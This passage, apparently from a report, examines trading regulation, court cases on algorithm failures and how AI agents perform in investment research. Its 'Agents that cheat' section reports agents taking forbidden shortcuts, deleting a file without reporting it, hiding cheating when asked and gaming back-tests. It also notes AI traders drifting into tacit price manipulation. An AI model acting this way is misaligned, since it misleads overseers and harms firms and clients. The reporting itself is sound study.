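RTS 6, the technical standard under the EU's main law on financial markets (MiFID II), describes the human work in more detail. A firm must employ enough staff with the skills to run its trading systems. A person designated by senior management must authorize each new algorithm and each substantial update. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, in which time a firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose $850,000.

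Article 12 of RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*) requires every firm to have a kill switch that works immediately on every venue it uses. The article doesn't require a person to trigger the switch.

Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and they must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA concludes from this that a firm using AI must be able to explain how the AI affects its algorithms' decisions. It also says a firm should consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. A program retrained on market data every night could therefore need approval every morning, unless the firm defines in advance which updates are too small to matter.

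Every year the risk department must assess the firm's compliance with RTS 6 article by article, and senior management must approve the result. A firm may outsource its risk management, but in ESMA's view someone inside the firm must still help set the limits on its orders. RTS 6 is binding, but ESMA (2026) describes its briefing as a nonbinding tool for national regulators.

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU and combines it with rules that make individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019, regulators must approve the people who hold a firm's most senior posts. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms themselves must certify every year that certain less senior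 staff are fit for their jobs, including people who approve trading algorithms or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the rules. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirements from statute so that regulators could design lighter ones.

Regulators have rarely used these powers against individuals, but in 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 after the bank's move to a new computer system had locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million. The case did not involve trading, but a senior manager who oversees trading algorithms has the same kind of duty.

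### Rules about models and AI

American bank regulators recently relaxed their guidance on banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced 2011 guidance that called for "effective challenge" of those models. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticize a bank for departing from it. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

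The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask for comments on how banks use AI. For now, banks have less official guidance on checking a language model used to read risk reports than on checking a value-at-risk model.

The change tests the regulatory explanation. If banks employed model validators only because examiners expected it, they should now begin to cut those jobs. If the jobs remain, the validators probably catch enough errors to be worth their pay.

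The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in its high-risk category, but algorithmic trading isn't in that category. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review, so trading could be added later. An AI system that deals directly with individual people may have to disclose that it is an AI, but this doesn't require a person to be in charge of the trading.

### Cases about what people knew

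When a model has caused a loss, courts and regulators have mostly asked what the people behind it knew. One example is a coding mistake at AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative manager in California. In 2007 programmers connected a new risk model to the program that chose the firm's portfolios. Some parts of the risk model supplied figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the programmers failed to convert them to the same scale. A 2 percent risk supplied as 0.02, for example, counts for almost nothing beside risks supplied as 3 or 5, so the program gave too little weight to certain risks that many stocks share.

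An employee found the error in June 2009 and told Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder. According to the SEC, Rosenberg told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not fix it at that time. Clients learned of it only in April 2010. In 2011 the firm and its affiliates agreed to pay clients $217 million for their losses and to pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The SEC's case rested largely on the concealment, since an honest mistake in code isn't fraud.

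By March 2019, employees at Two Sigma, a large quantitative manager in New York, had recognized that some staff could change stored values that the live trading models used. The SEC found that the firm didn't adequately fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher changed more than a dozen models without permission. As a result, some of the firm's funds gained more than $400 million, while others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and in January 2025 agreed to a $90 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Prosecutors later charged the researcher with fraud.

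In both cases a person found the problem and the firm failed to act on it. If an AI system logs a fault and nobody reads the log, it is unclear whether the firm knows about the fault. The Knight case suggests that regulators won't be very forgiving. WilmerHale notes that the SEC treated the 97 unread emails as a missed chance to fix the router.

Criminal law usually depends on intent, and a program can be evidence of it. In 2011, Michael Coscia, a futures trader, hired a programmer to build software that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. If he wanted to sell a few contracts at a slightly higher price, the program briefly showed large orders to buy, other traders raised their bids, and his small sell order went through. The program then canceled the large orders, usually within a fraction of a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly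 ten weeks from this practice, which is called spoofing.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were in the market. But he had asked for a program that canceled them as soon as someone began accepting them. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders and only 0.08 percent of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy". A jury convicted him in 2015, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Prosecutors also tried a programmer who had built software for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao, but the jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

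*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, concerned trades that nobody had intended. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault in its systems left very few orders in the order book, and a program run by the market maker B2C2 sold about 309 ether at roughly 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth around $3.7 million, for ether worth about $15,000. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

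Under the law of mistake, a court can cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental error. Here programs made the trades on both sides, and they didn't know anything in the relevant sense. Four of the five judges looked instead at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until it traded. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback in case market data disappeared, and the four judges accepted that he hadn't been trying to exploit someone else's mistake. They therefore held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

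This method works for a program that follows its programmer's instructions. It would be much harder to apply to an AI that devised its own strategy, because the programmer might know nothing about the kind of trade it would make. The trial judge expressly left open what the law should be for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

The dispute that came closest to testing an investment AI in court was between Tyndaris, a Monaco fund manager, and a company belonging to the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li. Tyndaris managed $2.5 billion for Li's company, much of it borrowed, using a system called K1 that read news and social media to predict American stock futures. In February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million in a single day. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's company counterclaimed for about $23 million, mainly on the grounds that Tyndaris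 had exaggerated what K1 could do. The case was therefore about what people had told a client rather than whether the AI's trading was negligent. The parties reportedly settled before trial.

### Whether the law keeps people employed

Firms have to employ somebody to meet these duties, but the numbers look small. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* gives the SEC's estimate that 500 firms each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the market access rule. At 2,000 hours for a full-time job, that comes to

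500 × 160 ÷ 2,000 = 40 jobs

in the whole country. The estimate is mainly for reviews and records and leaves out the people who watch trading all day, so the true figure is certainly higher. Still, Hudson River Trading alone added at least 200 people in under a year.

Proprietary firms trade only their own money, so they have no duties to clients, but they are still regulated. In Europe, RTS 6 applies even to exchange members that don't need an investment firm license. In the United States, an SEC rule change that took effect in 2024 brought in many of the proprietary stock traders that FINRA didn't already oversee. These firms are therefore a good test of whether clients keep people employed, but not of whether regulation does.

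Optiver in Amsterdam and XTX Markets in London are a better comparison because both trade under versions of RTS 6, yet Optiver employs nearly nine times as many people. If XTX's small staff is enough to satisfy regulators, most of Optiver's employees must be there for other reasons.

In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates American futures trading, proposed detailed rules for automated traders, including registration for some proprietary firms and controls over how traders developed their programs. It dropped the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for the exchanges instead. Chicago firms such as Jump Trading kept hiring, but they also trade stocks and operate in Europe, so they would have needed much of the compliance staff anyway.

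Cryptocurrency comes closer to a market without rules, at least in its early years. In *Rise of the Machines?*, Petukhina, Reule and Härdle (2020) proposed a way to look for people in it. Crypto markets never close, but people get tired and hungry. If trading rises and falls with the working day, they reasoned, people rather than programs are probably driving it. They applied this idea to five-minute price and volume data from July and August 2018. Such data are little help in judging whether people supervise the programs, because a market maker with no staff would still trade less when its customers are asleep.

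The Quoine case is more revealing, although it covers only one night. Both companies let programs trade late in the evening, and Quoine's staff didn't reverse the trades until the next day. RTS 6 would have required a European stock trading firm to have people monitoring in real time. So firms may well have monitored trading less closely where no rule required it, but they still employed people to design the programs and deal with the consequences.

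The law probably matters most for certain jobs. A trading firm would want good researchers under any rules, but without RTS 6 it might not pay for a second monitor who is independent of the trading desk. The law also seems to be the reason firms employ licensed principals whose main task is to sign off on reviews that software has prepared.

### Whether required overseers do any good

A person whom the law requires to watch a machine may end up taking the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the company and the technology. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention focused on operators' errors although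 the automated systems had given them confusing information. In trading, the obvious candidate is a junior employee on the night shift with a kill switch, 18 visible lines of alerts and a few seconds to decide.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that such oversight often fails at its main purpose. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on the public use of algorithms, for example by judges who see a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that the human may disagree with it, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the vast majority of research on how people use algorithms shows that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. A human overseer can then make things worse, because a government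 feels safe adopting a bad algorithm and its supplier can blame the official who used it.

This fits the experiment in Pisa, where overrides made a good trading program less useful. But Green defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. In trading terms, that is approval, which financial rules rarely require. Green's criticism applies much more to the trader who clicks through soft blocks than to the risk department that sets hard ones.

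Green's own remedy also looks much like parts of RTS 6. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any human oversight will work. Trading firms already have to test and document an algorithm before they deploy it. The main differences are that Green wants the public to review and approve the justification, and that trading firms don't have to prove to a regulator that the people who monitor trading are good at it.

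Formal penalties in finance haven't closely followed Elish's pattern. The SEC penalized Knight rather than the technician who missed a server, and British regulators fined Citigroup, not its trader, for the bank's weak controls. According to a FINRA notice quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA on Supervision* (2022), FINRA will "look first" to senior business managers and supervisors when supervision fails. It will charge a chief compliance officer under the supervision rule only if the firm had given that officer supervisory duties. But a firm can blame and dismiss a junior employee without involving a regulator, and such dismissals rarely become public.

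Holding a person responsible can also improve controls even if that person never catches a fault. A manager who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps has a reason to pay for tests, limits and alarms beforehand. This effect should be stronger at a fund that manages other people's money than at a proprietary firm. Knight's loss fell on its own shareholders, but Two Sigma's error cost some of its clients $165 million. Without legal liability, Two Sigma could have left those clients with the loss and suffered only in reputation.

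None of this requires the responsible person to be good at watching screens. They need authority over the budget and something to lose.

### What would let an AI take the supervisor's place

Firms can already use software for much of the checking. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral, meaning that the same duties apply whatever tools a firm uses. Removing people entirely is difficult because several of those duties belong to someone with a particular license, title or job.

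| Duty | Who has it now | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing trades (US) | A registered principal, who can review selectively | FINRA would have to accept a tested system in place of a licensed person |
| Certifying the controls (US) | The chief executive | The company would have to certify them itself, backed by capital or insurance |
| Authorizing a new algorithm (EU) | A person whom senior management designates | The EU would have to let a separate system give the authorization |
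| Monitoring in real time (EU) | The trader in charge and an independent risk function | Regulators would have to decide when one AI is independent of another |
| Answering for a business area (UK) | A senior manager | Parliament would have to replace personal penalties with heavier ones on the firm |

A license is probably the easiest requirement for an AI supervisor to meet, since an AI could pass the exam. Independence is harder, because FINRA doesn't let people supervise themselves, and the same reasoning should exclude an AI supervisor that runs on the same underlying model as the trading program. A regulator could instead require the two to use models from different developers and test whether those models make different mistakes.

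Penalties are the hardest part, because a fine, a ban or a prison sentence gives an AI no reason to be careful unless its developers have given it one. Lawmakers could make the company solely liable for any harm its systems cause, whether or not anyone was at fault, and require it to hold enough capital or insurance to pay for that harm. Company owners would then have a strong reason to choose the best supervisor available, human or not. But this wouldn't work well for deliberate wrongdoing, because Coscia's profits were small compared with three years in prison, while a rich firm might treat a fine as a business expense.

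The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took FINRA's 2026 report to mean that FINRA expects "at least some level of human oversight and/or modified quality ..." when brokers use generative AI. The "and/or" leaves some room for a firm to test its systems thoroughly instead of having a person check every answer. In January 2026 FINRA described how firms were beginning to use AI agents and asked them for feedback, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

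FINRA's latest advice is more cautious. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the regulator's report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026. A quarter of FINRA's member firms told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA worries that agents can drift beyond their assigned task, compound their own errors and leave too little evidence for anyone to check afterwards. It suggests that firms limit what agents can access, log their actions in detail and make clear who has the authority to shut them down.

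FINRA also suggests, but does not require, keeping AI agents out of systems for trading, payments and changes to customers' accounts. A firm that followed this suggestion strictly couldn't let an AI agent operate the kill switch, because canceling orders requires access to the trading system.

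## How general-purpose AI performs in trading and investment research

FINRA's advice concerns AI agents, which can do far more of a firm's work than older research software could. Most of that software automated a single step. Genetic programming, for example, represents each trading formula as a tree of prices, volumes and arithmetic operations, varies the trees and keeps those with the best back-tests. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* lists this among several methods for searching a huge number of possible formulas. But such a program can't detect that its data leave out bankrupt companies, or explain a loss to a client.

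An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database and a place to run code. It works through a task in many steps, choosing each one based on the last. Given the imaginary fund's 100-day breakout rule, an agent could look up earlier research, write the code, run the back-test, discover that three stocks produced most of the profit and draft a memo for the investment committee. Another agent could later compare the live trades with the back-test and flag any divergence. Researchers used to carry results from one program to the next, and an agent that does all the steps removes much of that work.

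### How capable the models are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's general ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

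METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounting for how much people differ in speed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The latest horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

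Models do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is hard to do when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a research direction and deciding whether a trading strategy has stopped working both have this problem.

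Ordinary work also seems to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a five-hour horizon on benchmarks would shrink to about nine minutes in real research. A quant's work probably falls between benchmark tasks and such research, since a back-test gives a clear score but its data are often messy.

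Forecasting is closer to what a fund needs, and AI has nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI bots and professionals answer the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. The smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The four highest-ranked individual participants were still people.

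A forecaster as good as a professional may still make no money in the market. If a model puts the chance of a merger at 80 percent and the share price already implies 80 percent, there is no trade to make. A fund needs a forecast more accurate than the one implied by the price, which reflects the views of many well-paid people and the output of many programs.

### Reciting history in a back-test

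Language models pose an unusual problem for back-tests because their training data may describe the test period. A rule that buys stocks at a 100-day high contains no information about 2023, so 2023 prices are a fair, if noisy, test of it. But a language model was probably trained on articles explaining that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023 because of demand for AI chips. If a researcher gives it data from January 2023 and asks whether to buy Nvidia, the model can answer from memory.

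In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by testing five published trading agents. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks during two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The market rose 13.8 percent in the first period and 13.4 percent in the second, so the market's direction can't explain a large difference in results.

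Every agent did much worse in 2024. Total returns fell by 50 to 72 percent, and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the interest on cash by the volatility of returns, fell by 51 to 62 percent. *Profit Mirage* says returns collapsed to "a statistical zero", but these figures don't show that. Still, the profit that remained in 2024 wasn't necessarily due to skill, because an agent that simply held the index would have made money in both periods.

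Two periods are a small sample, and 2024 may have been harder for some other reason. Li and colleagues also tested the models' memory directly, which strengthens the evidence. They asked three models 2,000 questions about 2022 and the first half of 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on March 15, 2022. An answer within 1 percent earned full marks. The models averaged 85 percent on prices and 90 percent on how a stock had moved over weeks or months.

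In another test, Li and colleagues removed earnings reports from the agents' inputs or replaced past prices with random ones, then checked whether the agents' predictions changed. FinMem, the agent most affected by memory, kept the same prediction 82 percent of the time, and the least affected agent did so 69 percent of the time. Some of the altered facts may not have mattered to the decision, but an agent using the information it was given should have changed its predictions more often.

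Training a model further on financial data can make it less accurate on data it hasn't seen. When Li and colleagues did this with a small version of Meta's Llama, its accuracy on the period it was trained on rose from 55 to 77 percent, but its accuracy on unfamiliar data fell by 18 percent.

Their remedy is to have the model write a strategy as code, which then trades using only the data it receives. On new data, this achieved a Sharpe ratio 1.4 times that of the best alternative. It probably doesn't remove the leak completely, because a model that has learned which kinds of strategy did well in 2021 can write one of them without using any memorized prices.

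The only clean test of a model uses data from after its training ended, and the newest models have the least such data. A fund that adopts a new model every few months will only ever have a short clean record for its current model.

The more strategies a researcher tests, the better the best one will look by chance, and agents make this older problem worse because they can test so many. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 unrelated strategies with no skill on one year of data. The best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2, which would be an excellent result for most funds. With 100,000 strategies, it would be about 4.4. Using ten years of data would lower these figures to about 1.0 and 1.4, but a language model has already learned about most of those years from its training data.

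### Trials with real money

Live trading avoids the memory problem because future prices can't be in a model's training data. The best-known public trial is Alpha Arena, run by the American AI lab Nof1. It gives each of several leading models real money to trade without human help and publishes the results, according to a report by the Chinese news site Sina, *What Did Alpha Arena's Two Seasons Test?* (2026).

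The first season ran for about 17 days, from mid-October to November 3, 2025. Each of six models received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, often with borrowed money.

| Model | Return, first season |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −31% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −57% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −63% |

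Bitcoin ended the season close to where it had started, so holding it would have beaten four of the six models. Someone who had split their money equally among all six would have lost about 28 percent. A second season, which ran for two weeks in November and December 2025, used American stocks. An experimental version of Grok gained about 12 percent on average, while the other models lost money in a market that rose by about 3 percent.

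These results don't support handing a fund to a 2025 model, but they prove very little about which model was best. The rule of thumb for telling skill from luck, a yearly ratio times √years above 2, can be turned around to give

years needed = (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)²

To pass the test in seventeen days, or 0.047 of a year, a model would need an annual Sharpe ratio above 9. Almost no strategy that people have run with much money has come near that. Alpha Arena also compared several models at once, so one would have come first even if none had any skill.

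A fund with real skill can have bad luck during the test, so it has only about an even chance of passing after the number of years the formula gives. For an 80 percent chance, it needs about twice as long.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Even chance of passing | 80 percent chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

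A good hedge fund might have a ratio of 1. It would take eight years of results to show that an AI had the same ratio. The firm could judge all the models it used in those years as if they were one manager, but the early results would come from much weaker models than the current one.

A market maker that does thousands of small, largely separate trades a day can have a very high Sharpe ratio, and it may know within weeks whether a new program is better than the old one. So evidence that would justify trusting an AI should arrive soonest in the businesses that are already most automated. It will arrive last for decisions about which way currencies or interest rates will move over the next year.

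### What funds and banks let agents do

Hedge funds already use agents for a lot of research. Some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Bridgewater is extending the methods of its AI group, AIA Labs, across the firm. Man Group announced in 2025 that a system called AlphaGPT could propose trading signals, code them and back-test them, but a human investment committee still decided which ones to trade.

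Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from having it come up with the investment case. According to *Three Concerns About AI Trading* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. Execution algorithms at these firms decide trades all day, and since 2024 Bridgewater has run a fund that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions, with people overseeing it. The restriction therefore seems to apply to systems that choose their own steps.

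Hedge funds generally report returns to their clients, not the public. Even a published return would be hard to interpret, because people at these funds still set the risk limits and decide which of the AI's ideas to trade. Good returns might come from an AI agent's research or from a committee's decision to reject most of it.

The best figures on autonomy come from a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms completed the full version.

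| What the firm reported about agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Uses agents of some kind | 80% |
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within preset rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9 percent used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, or expected to within a year. The sample includes banks and insurers as well as investment firms, so many may have had few trades to execute.

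The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous edition of the survey, also reported a figure of 2 percent, but that was the share of AI *uses* in which the system decided entirely on its own. The 2026 figure is the share of *firms* with at least one broadly autonomous agent, so the matching numbers don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

The definition of autonomy matters even more in a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58 percent of all firms, compared with 2 percent in the British survey. Most of the difference disappears if agents that act within preset rules count as autonomous, but that definition would also include ordinary execution algorithms.

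### Agents that cheat

One good reason to keep agents away from live trading is that they sometimes cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents take a forbidden shortcut while doing ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

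Cheating rates vary widely between models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal gives 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

An agent that a firm judges by its back-tests can cheat to improve its score, for example by leaving out trading costs, choosing a favorable test period or giving a formula the next day's price. If a firm gave its agents 1,000 research tasks a month, a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8 results that involved cheating, and a rate of 8 percent would mean 80. At the lower rate, a reviewer who checked 100 of the 1,000 results at random would find fewer than one case of cheating on average.

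Asking an AI agent about its own work isn't a reliable way to check it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An agent that supervises a trading program would be of little use if it hid its own mistakes, so a firm would want records that the agent can't edit.

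These percentages don't apply directly to a trading firm. Gray Swan looks for situations in which agents misbehave, and a firm can prevent many shortcuts by keeping the final test data where the agent can't reach it. The tests also don't compare agents with people, who break rules and hide mistakes too, as the Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg cases showed. Still, the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent means that a firm's choice of model could matter more than whether it uses agents at all.

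### People who stop checking

Human reviewers only help if they check the AI's work. Hedgeweek reports that Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to depend too much on AI output. His warning is an opinion rather than a measurement, and he has a reason to voice it because his firm sells human judgment as well as models. But it fits Bainbridge's 1983 prediction and the case of the Citigroup trader who clicked through 711 alerts.

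The British survey contains stronger evidence that checking lags behind use. Of the firms that completed it in full, 94 percent had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported continuous monitoring and about half periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. According to Ifeng, 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of those outside systems, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A person who approves the output of a system that nobody at the firm understands is formally in the loop but can judge little more than whether the answer looks odd.

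### Whether the caution is justified

Firms may leave trading decisions to people because AI systems aren't good enough yet, or out of caution and habit. There is decent evidence that the systems do fall short. Models do badly on METR's judgment tasks, agents cheat, and Aaron Linsky of Bridgewater's AI group said that keeping autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security risks is an unsolved problem. Citadel confines its agents to designated environments because of the same risks.

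However, some of the evidence is out of date. GPT-4o and the Alpha Arena contestants are far behind current models, and the bots went from 20 points behind professional forecasters to level with them in little more than a year. A manager who hasn't tried an agent since one lost money in 2025 is acting on habit.

A third probable cause of much of the caution is that firms can't yet tell whether an AI is good enough. If an AI macro trader had a true Sharpe ratio of 1, its employer would be right to hesitate for years, even though the AI was competent. Human track records pose the same statistical problem, but a firm can also judge a person by past jobs, references and how they argue in a meeting. These are weak evidence of skill, but managers are used to weighing them.

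Waiting for a person's review also costs little when decisions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 20 strategies a month and a person spends a day reviewing each. At $5,000 a day, this costs $100,000 a month. If one proposal in 100 would lose the firm $5 million and the reviewer catches half of those, the review saves an average of $500,000 a month, five times its cost. The same reviewer couldn't approve each of the strategies' trades. This may be why firms let agents do the research and people choose what to trade, while fixed programs do the trading.

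Businesses where results come quickly can help separate these explanations. If market makers keep agents out of their pricing even after months of clear results in the agents' favor, the reason would probably be habit. Speed could also be a reason, though, because a language model that takes a second to answer is far too slow to revise quotes. It is better suited to writing and checking the fast programs that do.

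### Similar models and shared losses

An agent that is safe for one firm could still be dangerous if every firm used it. In November 2026, the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned that many agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Quantitative funds lost money together in a similar way in August 2007.

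Sharing a model can make funds far more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten funds each mistakenly sell on 5 percent of days. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will practically never sell on the same day. If they all use the same model in the same way, they will all sell together on 5 percent of days, or about 12 times a year. Real funds would fall between these extremes, because they give their models different data, instructions and limits.

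Buying models from different developers may protect against shared errors less than one would hope. In the memory test in *Profit Mirage*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all recalled the same stretch of market history with high accuracy. Having read the same history makes them more likely to draw the same wrong conclusion from it, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. In the Metaculus contest, a team that combined all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots did. This hints at shared errors, because combining so many bots should have canceled out most of their errors if those were unrelated. Part of the shortfall must come from adding weak bots, though, so the result doesn't prove that good ones make the same mistakes.

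Firms also share suppliers. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported. A faulty update at one of them could cause several trading systems to miscalculate risk at the same time, even if the systems used different models.

Programs may also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. Ifeng describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI traders that never communicated gradually arrived at something like price manipulation by repeatedly reacting to one another. A person approving one firm's trades would be unlikely to catch this, because each trade would look normal. An exchange or a regulator would have a better chance because it can see everyone's orders.

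Having people make the final decision prevents shared losses only if they think differently from the models and from one another. Merger traders all bet on General Electric's purchase of Honeywell without help from AI. If portfolio managers at 50 funds ask the same model the same question before a committee meeting, the funds could end up holding the same position even though a person approved every trade.

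### Who keeps the gains

Competition may take away much of what a firm gains from better AI. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* notes that trading signals can decay as other traders crowd into them. AI agents should speed up this decay by making signals cheaper to find. Suppose a price pattern is worth $100 million a year, and a fund spends $2 million a year on computing to find and trade it. If the fund has the pattern to itself, it earns $98 million. If 50 funds run similar agents and find the same pattern, each gets at most $2 million, which just covers the computing cost. They would probably get less, because their own buying would move prices and shrink the pattern.

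A firm that stopped using agents at that point would still fall behind, because its rivals would keep finding new patterns first. The main winners could be ordinary investors, who would trade at more accurate prices, and the companies that sell computing power.

To earn more than its costs, a fund has to find something its competitors miss. Some automated search systems maintain variety within a firm by keeping a new signal only if it performs well and behaves differently enough from the signals already kept. A fund can't apply that rule to its competitors' signals because it can't see them. If its agents run on the same public model as everyone else's, even ideas that look unusual inside the fund may be common among its competitors.

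This gives a fund a reason to pay for researchers whose ideas don't come from the model, and may partly explain why trading firms have kept hiring as agents improve. But a fund can also set itself apart by buying data that nobody else has or by training a private model on its own trading records. XTX Markets has already done much of this with its own forecasting models.
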